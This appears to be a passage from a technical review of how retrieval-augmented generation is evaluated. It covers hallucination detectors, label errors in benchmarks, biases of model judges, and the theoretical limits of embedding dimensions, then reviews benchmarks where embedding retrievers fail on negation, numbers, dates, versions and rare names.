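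Even a good detector can give a poor estimate of a hallucination rate. People labelled 1,269 of RAGTruth's test claims unsupported and 15,102 supported. GauntletScore rejected about 1,150 of the unsupported claims, but also about 2,280 of the supported ones. Counting its rejections would therefore give a hallucination rate of 21%, compared with 8% from the human labels. A looser threshold would lower the estimate but let more unsupported claims through.

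Hallucinations are even harder to detect when the source is long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a collection with sources of up to 94,000 characters. They scored six detectors by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 was between 0.70 and 0.74 for sources under 1,000 characters. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.62 for sources over 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, a length that many clinical guidelines far exceed.

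Chen and colleagues also found that artificial errors are much easier to detect than natural ones. A model they trained for the task scored 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request, but 0.67 on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. A vendor's figure for "hallucinations detected" therefore means little if it comes from a test on errors the vendor planted.

### Errors in the human labels

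Some of the apparent failures are annotators' mistakes. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sentence.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked the labels of 1,749 items from 14 collections, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Language models flagged 344 labels as doubtful, and pairs of researchers then reviewed them, at first agreeing on just 52.4%. The researchers judged 117 items (6.7% of the full 1,749) mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. One ambiguous claim could be verified only by a reader who knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

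These corrections changed the rankings. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models, and the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Of 50 sampled ExpertQA items labelled "unsupported", only 29 kept that label in the cleaned set, so the low scores on ExpertQA partly reflect its labels. However, people reviewed only labels that a model had disputed, so mistakes that the models shared with the original labeller stayed in the data. This probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are.

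Replacing the human labellers with a model is worse, because it can inflate a detector's score. Chen and colleagues had a language model label TRIVIA+, and 74.9% of its labels were right. They then used those labels to test a detector that ran on a variant of the same prompt. The detector's F1 was 0.93 on the model's labels and 0.69 on the human labels. Most of the difference came from the two prompts producing the same errors.

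### Human and model judges at TREC

TREC's RAG track compares human and automatic judges on answers from many competing systems. For the 2024 track, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, collected 10,907 human labels on 45 sets of answers to 36 queries. Human assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited by a sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

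When assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Some matches happen by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}\approx\frac{0.56-0.34}{1-0.34}\approx0.33$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a separate batch, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Part of that rise may come from assessors deferring to the label.

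GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors, who chose "no support" 2,338 times when labelling from scratch, compared with 1,211 times for GPT-4o. Another person then relabelled 537 disputed pairs. Among the disputed pairs from the first batch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle of passages, and some seemed to rely on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or gave "partial support" to a passage that was only on the same theme.

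The two kinds of judge agreed much better on which systems were best. Kendall's tau measures this by taking every pair of systems and checking whether both judges put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Thakur and colleagues report values above 0.79, which means about nine in ten pairs were in the same order. For the nugget scores of the same year, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites values from 0.727 to 0.901.

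The 2025 track gave similar results with a newer judge, the open model GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists human and model scores, and the model's are usually higher. The run that ranked first with both judges scored 84% for citation support from human raters and 95% from the model. The model can also reverse the order of two runs. Human raters gave one run 57% and another 41%, while the model gave them 63% and 68%. For passage relevance, graded on a five-point scale, the best automatic labels matched the human grade only 34% of the time.

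A model judge is therefore reasonably good at ranking many systems, but much less reliable for deciding which of two is better or for estimating what share of an answer's sentences are supported.

### Oak's test of its lesson judge

*Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oak National Academy turned its curriculum principles into 24 criteria for judging the teaching quality of lessons from its planning assistant, Aila. Nineteen criteria use a scale from 1 to 5, including whether answers are factual, whether the level suits the pupils' age and whether the starter quiz tests prior knowledge. The other five are true or false, such as whether a quiz repeats a question. GPT-4o receives a separate prompt for each criterion and returns a score with a written justification.

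The judge scored 4,985 lessons in five subjects for pupils aged 5 to 16. Teachers had made 2,249 of them with Aila, and Aila had produced the other 2,736 in one go, without a user's input or an existing Oak lesson to work from. Scores were consistently below average on one criterion, which was whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question were "minimally different" from the right answer, so that pupils had to think.

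To find out whether the problem lay with the quizzes or the judge, Oak asked 20 of its own qualified teachers, who had 14 years' experience on average, to rate questions on the same scale. After excluding one teacher's unreliable ratings, the researchers had scores for 311 questions, each rated by one teacher.

The automatic judge was far too strict. It scored 75% of the questions lower than the teacher did and only 19% the same. One question asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The right answer was a constitutional monarchy, and the wrong options were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. A teacher gave the question 4, with the reservation that pupils might not know about socialism at that stage. The judge gave it 2 because the options were "fundamentally different" political structures. It applied the phrase "minimally different"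 literally, while the teacher considered whether a pupil might plausibly choose each option.

The researchers then sorted the teachers' written reasons into themes. Weak questions often had one positive option among three negative ones, or a right answer that repeated words from the question. In strong questions, all the options belonged to the same category and the wrong ones reflected common misconceptions. In the revised prompt, the researchers told the judge to consider plausibility, what the options had in common and whether they had a similar structure, and included eleven example questions with scores and reasons. With this prompt, the judge gave the French question a 4.

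| Judge compared with teachers, 311 questions | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 19% | 27% |
| Judge lower | 75% | 62% |
| Judge higher | 6% | 11% |
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The improvement is statistically significant, but agreement is still weak. A mean squared error of 2.95 corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

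The gain may also be somewhat inflated, because the themes and examples in the new prompt came from the same 311 questions that the researchers used to test it. A fresh set of questions would have been a fairer test. There was also only one teacher per question, so nobody knows how closely two teachers would have agreed, and that level of agreement limits how well any judge could do.

Clark and colleagues argue that a strict judge is better than a lenient one because it flags more potential problems. Strictness makes sense for finding questions to improve, but it would make a published quality score misleading. They later added the findings to Aila's prompt and say in *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?* that its quizzes improved, but they give no figures. The study compared the judge with teachers on only one of the 24 criteria, so it provides no evidence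 on how well the judge assesses factual accuracy or suitability for age.

Another way to make a judge's standards explicit is to supply official ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, built a system that marks students' practice answers for the school-leaving exam in New South Wales. Its prompts include the syllabus and the exam authority's definitions of words such as "explain", which requires students to give a cause and an effect. In a preliminary evaluation, its marks were comparable to those of human tutors.

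### Position, length and self-preference

One well-known bias of automatic judges that compare two answers is favouring an answer because of its position. If a judge picks the first answer in 60% of comparisons between equally good answers, a system whose answers always come first will win 60% of the time without being any better. The usual correction is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only about 65% of the time. Newer judges may be more consistent, but the check takes only one extra run per comparison.

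Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in about 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in about 9%. Researchers can limit answer length, as TREC does with its 400-word cap, or estimate statistically what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This bias matters when comparing retrieval systems, because a system that fetches more material may write longer answers.

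The third bias, a preference for the judge's own writing, is why FACTS Grounding averages judges from different companies. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes, and only human labels can reveal an error that all the judges share. In Thakur and colleagues' disputed cases, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the original assessors (a kappa of 0.60 against −0.20 in the from-scratch batch). On FaithBench, a majority vote of three models scored 80.7%, barely above the 79.5% that the best of them scored alone.

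### Support without use

A citation can support a sentence that the model would have written anyway. For example, a model may write from its training that water boils at 100 °C, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The support score will be perfect, but the model might have written the same sentence if the page had contained a misprint. This matters for a curated store because experts' corrections improve the output only if the model uses the stored content. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

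To test for use, researchers change the source and watch the output. The simplest test removes the cited passage and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentence:

$$\text{effect of a passage}=\log p(\text{sentence}\mid\text{all passages})-\log p(\text{sentence}\mid\text{all passages but this one})$$

An effect near zero suggests that the model did not need the passage, but it could also mean that another passage contains the same fact. To account for this, ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes many different combinations of passages and estimates how much each passage contributes. A researcher can also alter a fact in the passage, say from 100 °C to 90 °C, and see whether the answer changes to match.

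To test whether a model uses the sources it cites, Wallat and colleagues (2024) inserted a statement the model had already produced into an unrelated document and checked whether the model would then cite that document. They concluded that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the source. TREC assessors cannot detect this when they label support, since they see only the finished sentence and the passage.

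### Reading a reported hallucination rate

On Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 12.1% and the much older GPT-4.1 had 5.6%, according to Hobbs and Hinson. These rates alone don't establish that the newer model is less reliable, because they are based on labels from Vectara's own detection model and include its false alarms and misses. If the detector wrongly rejects more of one model's summaries, perhaps because that model paraphrases more, that model will look worse. A sample of human labels for each model would show whether this is happening.

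Error rates depend just as much on the unit counted. Vectara counts whole summaries, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary count as an error. In RAGTruth, human raters found 8% of test claims unsupported, but 29% of the answers in its question-answering part contained at least one error. The two figures cover somewhat different material, but most of the gap probably comes from counting claims in one and answers in the other.

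The meaning of a score also depends on which source the labeller used. Vectara's detector checks output only against the supplied article, so its rate reflects groundedness, not factual accuracy. To find out how often a system gives a wrong dose, a doctor needs a test in which someone checks the answers against the current guideline.

Measuring the rate on more items makes it more precise. With 100 summaries, a measured rate of 12% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With Vectara's 7,700 articles, the margin is under one point. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-4.1, but a larger sample does not correct the bias that arises if the detector makes different errors on the two models' summaries.

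## Mathematical results on what embeddings can represent

A similarity search can return the right passages only if some query vector scores them above everything else in the store. With too few dimensions (numbers per vector), such a query may not exist. Suppose each of three lessons has a single number as its embedding, 1, 2 or 3, and the score is the query's number times the lesson's. A positive query ranks the lessons 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no query can make lessons 1 and 3 the top two. Adding each number's square as a second dimension solves the problem. The embeddings become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the query (−4, 1) scores them −3, −4 and −3, which puts lessons 1 and 3 above lesson 2.

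Real embeddings have far more dimensions than this, but also far more combinations of documents to cover. A store of 50,000 documents contains 1.25 billion pairs and about 7.7 × 10<sup>311</sup> sets of 100. Researchers have therefore asked whether, for a fixed number of dimensions, every set of *k* documents has a query vector that retrieves it.

### Relevance as a matrix

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits which sets of documents a search can return. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It starts from a relevance matrix *A*, with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 otherwise.

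The scores form a second matrix, *B*. Its entry for query *i* and document *j* is the dot product of their vectors, the numerator of the cosine formula. If every vector has *d* numbers, the rank of *B* (the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a linear combination of the others) cannot exceed *d*. The search succeeds if each row of *B* has higher scores for the relevant documents than for the rest. The smallest dimension that works is therefore the lowest rank of any matrix that meets this condition.

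That number is hard to calculate, but it is almost the same as one that mathematicians have studied since the 1980s. Replace each 0 in *A* with −1 to get a matrix *M* of plus and minus ones. The sign-rank of *M* is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs:

$$\text{sign-rank}(M)-1\;\le\;\text{smallest workable dimension}\;\le\;\text{sign-rank}(M)$$

The possible difference of one arises because the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant scores can vary from query to query. Subtracting each query's cut-off from its row of scores makes the scores positive for relevant documents and negative for the others, but it can raise the rank by one.

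For any given number, there are relevance matrices with a higher sign-rank. So for any fixed embedding dimension, there are retrieval tasks that no embedding model of that dimension can perform, however good its training data. The theorem doesn't identify those tasks or show that they have a practical use.

### Optimising the vectors directly

To find out how many documents a given embedding dimension can handle, Weller and colleagues ran a test without text. They gave each document and query a random vector, then adjusted the vectors directly using the correct answers. They regarded this as the best case because a real embedding model has to produce its vectors from text and cannot see the test answers.

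They set *k* = 2 and included a query for every pair of documents. They then added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every query right. This happened at 10 documents in four dimensions, 36 in ten, 120 in twenty and 626 in forty-five. A cubic curve fits these breaking points closely:

$$n\approx-10.53+4.03d+0.052d^2+0.0037d^3$$

Extrapolating the curve to the sizes of real embeddings gives a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. However, 4,096 is about ninety times the largest dimension tested. The experiment also relied on the vectors that one optimiser found, and better ones may exist.

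### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues then turned the same pattern into ordinary sentences. Each document in their LIMIT dataset describes an invented person and lists fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as apples, and exactly two people do. All the answers come from 46 of the 50,000 documents. Those 46 form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents.

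The table gives recall, the share of relevant documents found, for leading embedding models of 2025 at full size, BM25 keyword search, and a multi-vector model. The multi-vector model keeps a vector for each word fragment and matches each fragment of the query to the closest one in the document.

| Search method | 50,000 documents, recall at 2 | 50,000 documents, recall at 100 | 46 documents, recall at 2 | 46 documents, recall at 20 |
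|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
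| Random choice | 0.004% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |

These scores are very low for such simple questions. Qwen3 Embedding had the best average of the six embedding models on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, but on these questions its top 100 results included fewer than one in twenty of the relevant people. By contrast, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with the text of all 46 documents.

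BM25 does well partly because the query and the document use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embedding's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

Longer vectors improved Promptriever's recall at 2 on the small set, from 6.1% with 32 dimensions to 54.3% with 4,096. But the directly optimised vectors had handled 46 documents with only 12 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be the main reason models with thousands of them failed.

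### Any pair in four dimensions

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) replied in *R<sup>2k</sup> is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They proved that 2*k* dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of up to *k* documents by dot product, however many documents the store holds. Cosine similarity needs at most one more dimension.

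Their proof places the documents along a curve, as in the three-lesson example. For pairs, *k* = 2, so document *t* goes at (*t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). To select documents 2 and 4, we need a score that is highest at *t* = 2 and *t* = 4 and lower everywhere else. One such score is:

$$64-(t-2)^2(t-4)^2=96t-52t^2+12t^3-t^4$$

The squared terms are zero at 2 and 4 and make the score lower at every other whole number. The right-hand side is the dot product of document *t* with the query vector (96, −52, 12, −1):

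| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 55 |
| 2 | (2, 4, 8, 16) | **64** |
| 3 | (3, 9, 27, 81) | 63 |
| 4 | (4, 16, 64, 256) | **64** |
| 5 | (5, 25, 125, 625) | 55 |

The same method works for any other pair and any number of documents. For sets of *k* documents, the formula has *k* factors, each squared, so its highest power is *t*<sup>2k</sup> and 2*k* dimensions are enough.

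Documents 2 and 4 score only one point higher than document 3, 64 to 63, and the relative difference shrinks as the numbers grow. With 1,000 documents on the curve, the query for documents 998 and 1,000 gives each of them 996,004,000,000 points and document 999 one point less. Computers often store such numbers in 32 bits, which keeps about seven significant digits, so all three scores would round to the same value.

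Cosine similarity also divides each score by the length of the document's vector. With the query above, that would put document 1 first, because its vector is so short. The extra dimension fixes this by placing a 1 in front of each document vector and −63.5 in front of the query. Before the division, documents 2 and 4 then score 0.5, while documents 3, 1 and 5 score −0.5, −8.5 and −8.5. Dividing by a length cannot change a sign, so documents 2 and 4 still rank highest, although the cosines of documents 4 and 3 differ by only about 0.00006.

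*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) traces the 2*k* result to a 1985 construction by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. The matrix with a row for every set of *k* documents has a sign-rank of exactly 2*k* + 1 when there are at least 3*k* + 1 documents. Weller and colleagues accept that this sign-rank depends only on *k*. They have moved the sign-rank argument to an appendix, where they add that the construction generally needs infinite precision and is not feasible in practice.

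### How wide the gap can be

A useful search needs a gap in score between the lowest-scoring relevant document and the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Rewording a document or rounding its vector shifts the vector slightly, and it would not take much of either to close a gap of 0.00006.

Wang and colleagues calculated the widest gap that any arrangement can guarantee for every set of *k* documents out of *n*, with all vectors of length 1:

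$$\text{largest possible gap}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{k(n-1)(n-k)}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\quad\text{when }n\text{ is much larger than }k$$

In a large store, this is about 0.71 for pairs, 0.32 for sets of ten and 0.1 for sets of 100, and adding dimensions cannot raise it. For the five documents above, it is 1.02, about 17,000 times the gap in the example.

A wide gap does require the number of dimensions to grow with the store. Weller and colleagues' main theorem now covers this case. Let γ be the margin, meaning that relevant documents score at least γ above the cut-off and the others at least γ below it, so that the gap is 2γ. Then:

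$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The top line of the formula counts the possible sets. Queries for different sets need vectors some distance apart, and a space of *d* dimensions can hold only a limited number of such vectors. For 50,000 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 9 dimensions for pairs with a margin of 0.1, and 236 for sets of 100 with a margin of 0.05, which is about the widest margin possible for sets of that size. Ordinary embeddings have more dimensions than either minimum, but meeting the minimum does not guarantee success.

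Bangachev and colleagues proved that a gap close to the maximum can be achieved with a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of documents and *k* is the size of each set. No arrangement can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies the number of dimensions needed by only 1.6.

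| What the search must do for every set of *k* | Dimensions required |
|---|---|
| Rank the set first in exact arithmetic | 2*k*, or 2*k* + 1 for cosine similarity |
| Rank it first with a gap close to the maximum | Proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) |
| Rank it first with a gap above the maximum | Impossible in any number |

Limited precision rules out the smallest dimensions even without a required gap. If a query consists of four numbers of 8 bits each, there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, different queries. A store of 100,000 documents contains about 5 billion pairs. Each query has only one top pair, so some pairs can never be the top pair.

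### What training finds

These theorems change how the result of the free-embedding experiment should be interpreted. Its vectors all had length 1, so five dimensions should have been enough to represent pairs among any number of documents. The optimiser failed at 14 documents because it did not find the better arrangements that existed.

Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two training objectives. InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, compares each relevant document's score with the scores of all the others, and it again needed many more dimensions as documents were added. A sigmoid objective, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, needed about five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. Weller and colleagues point out that developers of text embeddings almost never use sigmoid objectives because these perform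 worse in practice, so the result may not carry over to real models.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they fixed each query vector at the average of its relevant documents' vectors and optimised only the document vectors. This left far fewer numbers to adjust, but the required dimension still grew only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the same shortfall in models that read text. They used 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT, whose questions take reasoning to match with the right documents. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a good query vector for each question. Recall with these vectors was 95% or more on nearly every dataset, even with a small 768-dimension model. With the models' own query vectors, recall rarely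 exceeded 50% and was often below 25%.

The 95% figure comes from query vectors calculated with the correct documents already known. Such vectors are easy to calculate with hundreds of numbers to adjust and usually only a few documents to find, but the wording of the question may not contain enough information to produce them. Still, the result shows that the positions of the document vectors are not the main obstacle on these datasets.

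Further training mostly improved the models' results on the questions they had trained on. On BRIGHT, the larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, reached an average recall of 98% on those questions and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, the figures were 100% and 6.8%, even though every relevant document had appeared in training. A multi-vector model scored 99.8% on the same new questions, perhaps because it can match words in the query directly to words in the document. It also stores many more numbers per document, and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether a single, much longer vector could do as well.

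Researchers disagree about how much training can help. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on LIMIT-style questions about other things people like, its recall at 10 reached only 2.8%. *On Strengths And Limitations Of Single-vector Embeddings* (2026) reports that training can improve recall substantially and attributes much of the failure to a mismatch between the similarity a model has learned and the relevance the task requires.

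Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query model can exist and yet be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the results completely. A small neural network can represent this rule. But a learner that uses only averages over the training data, as is roughly true of much standard training, needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. A program that examines individual examples can learn the rule quickly by solving linear equations. The difficulty therefore comes from the method of learning, and real searches may be very different from this task.

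### Which combinations people ask for

The theorems cover every possible set of *k* documents, but users want only a tiny fraction of those sets. Weller and colleagues estimated how unusual LIMIT is by measuring how much the relevant documents of different queries overlap. They added up each query's overlap with every other query, counting identical sets of relevant documents as 1, and averaged the totals. LIMIT scored 28.5, compared with 0.42 for SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 0 for Natural Questions, a set of general questions. The highest score among the four ordinary datasets was 0.59, for one whose queries come with detailed instructions about what counts as relevant.

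Those low figures don't show how often specialists need unusual combinations. A benchmark with a few hundred queries spread over a large collection will show little overlap, but thousands of teachers searching the same fifty fractions lessons would produce much more, especially if they combined conditions, such as Year 4 lessons that involve measuring and need no equipment. Measuring this would require a log of real requests with every relevant lesson marked, which none of these papers has. Weller and colleagues say they cannot predict which types of combination a model will fail on.

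Filtering by expert labels avoids the problem for conditions such as year and equipment, but not for conditions that nobody labelled.

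## Tests that show where embedding retrievers fail

An embedding model with many dimensions can still score the wrong passage higher than the right one. To find out when this happens, researchers often write pairs of nearly identical texts in which one detail, such as a "not", a number or a date, determines which text answers the question. Most of these tests are deliberately hard, so a low score shows which details a model misses but doesn't measure how often it fails on everyday requests.

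### Negation

The benchmark NevIR tests whether retrievers notice negation. It consists of pairs of nearly identical texts, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", with one question for each text. A retriever earns a point only if it ranks the right text first for both questions, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same text first both times and earns nothing, so it can score well below chance.

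Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) tested about 40 models on 1,380 of these pairs in *Reproducing NevIR*. People get essentially all of them right.

| Type of search | Model | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25 | 2.0% |
| Embedding | DPR | 6.5% |
| Embedding | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Embedding | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Multi-vector | ColBERTv1 | 19.8% |
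| Reranker | Jina reranker v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model as reranker | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model as reranker | o3-mini | 77.3% |

GritLM was the only embedding model to beat chance. Rerankers have an advantage because they read the question and the text together. They are also practical here. Two texts that differ by one "not" get similar scores in the first search, so it will usually return both and the reranker can choose between them. But rerankers' scores vary widely. RankLlama, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored only 31.6%, lower than the Jina model, which has 278 million.

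Further training is a weaker remedy. An embedding model trained on NevIR's own examples reached about 50%, but it did no better on ExcluIR, a set of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The training also damaged ordinary search. The version that did best on negation had an average reciprocal rank of 0.06 on general web questions. Choosing a version by its results on both negation and web questions raised that to 0.20 and lowered the NevIR score by about one point.

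Newer embedding models still have the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit passages to support the opposite claim. In one passage, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated". They then searched for the general topic and compared the two versions' scores. Where the edit altered less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of cases. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 58% and Jina's v5 model in 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

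BM25's scores probably changed when an edit removed a word that was also in the query. Its figure doesn't show that keyword search understands negation, since the query didn't specify either version. The edits were also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged that 88% of the edited passages no longer supported the original claim, while the other judged that 58% didn't.

### Numbers and measurements

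In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in the number. For example, a question might ask who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer giving Alice's stake as 20% and the other as 5%. On average, 13 embedding models rated the right answer as more similar to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A search of clinical notes could confuse a blood pressure of 120/80 with one of 180/110 in the same way.

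The format of the number made a large difference. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2% with numbers like 0.8, but no model got above 52.3% with four-digit integers.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found similar weaknesses in how 24 models compare quantities. In the two models they examined most closely, the embedding of "2.5 meters" is closer to that of "7.5 meters" than to that of "3 meters", apparently because the first two are written similarly. When given a quantity and two others to compare it with, the models placed the correct one closer 68% of the time on average, and the best model did so 75% of the time. Larger models weren't clearly better. The smallest version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 69.4% and the largest 68.8%. Opitz and Michail also trained a simple formula to give more weight to the vector entries that best predicted the real distances, but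 this helped only slightly.

None of the usual retrieval remedies has a measured gain on these two tests. A possible remedy that avoids embeddings is a database query. Deng and colleagues' questions come from a dataset that pairs each question with such a query, such as a request for all stocks with a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. The query compares the figures exactly, if they are already in a table.

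### Dates and versions

Two passages may each name a Director-General of the World Health Organization, and only one of those people held the post "between 2006 and 2017". Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, use this example to show that a passage can be on topic and still concern the wrong period. They trained a small extra module to compare times, and combined its score with the usual similarity:

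$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{similarity in meaning}+\alpha\times\text{match in time}$$

The method for creating the training examples represents each period as a bell curve on the calendar, centred on its midpoint and wider for longer periods. The time score can change when the question's and passage's periods are swapped. A passage about 2020 as a whole can match a question about one day in 2020, but a passage about one day is a poor match for a question about the whole year. Cosine similarity cannot make this distinction because it stays the same when the two are swapped.

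On TimeQA, which asks about facts that change over time, the module raised the mean reciprocal rank of four embedding models by 32% to 79%. E5's score, for example, rose from 0.33 to 0.53. On TempReason, which includes date arithmetic, the first relevant passage tended to rank higher, but recall in the top five fell for all four models, in one case from 90% to 79%. The researchers had set α to 0.8 for this set, so time largely outweighed meaning. A rule-based program for recognising dates did better than the module on TempReason but worse on TimeQA, so a developer would have to test both on their own collection.

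Versions of a document are even harder to tell apart, because the date or version number may appear only on the title page. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if an organisation changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", a question about the time limit is almost equally similar to both texts. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) tested this with software manuals in *VersionRAG*. One question was about the status of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript programs. Plain retrieval also returned the pages for versions 14 and 16, which give a different status.

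Their remedy is a label filter. A language model picks the version number out of the question, and the software searches only that version. Accuracy rose from 55% to 100% on the 20 questions about a particular version, and from 58% to 90% on all 100 questions. Those results used DeepSeek-R1 70B to label the documents, interpret the questions and write the answers. With the smaller Llama 3 8B, the overall gain was only eight percentage points. Even the larger model found only 60% of the changes that no changelog recorded, and the test had only ten questions about them.

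### Rare names and exact terms

Embedding models are particularly poor at telling apart similar names, such as those of the popes John X and John XIX, when the people are obscure. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups PopQA's questions about people, places and works by how well known their subjects are. The table gives the share of questions in each group for which at least one of the top ten retrieved passages contained the answer.

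| Search method | Rare subjects | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| Contriever with extra training (RPDR) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The extra training used about 22,000 computer-generated questions on little-known subjects. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions whose wording a second model could reconstruct from the embedding, expecting these to be easier to learn from. Training on a random selection instead gave 66.8% on rare subjects, so most of the gain came from training on rare names rather than from the filtering. The retrained model still had trouble with names that have complex spellings. Sending each question to either BM25 or the retrained model, depending on the name, improved results by another 4.6%.

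The gap between embedding models and BM25 may be narrowing. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which embedding models fell far behind BM25 on EntityQuestions, another set of simple factual questions. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, NV-Embed scored 48.4% on the rare subjects in that set and BM25 scored 48.3%.

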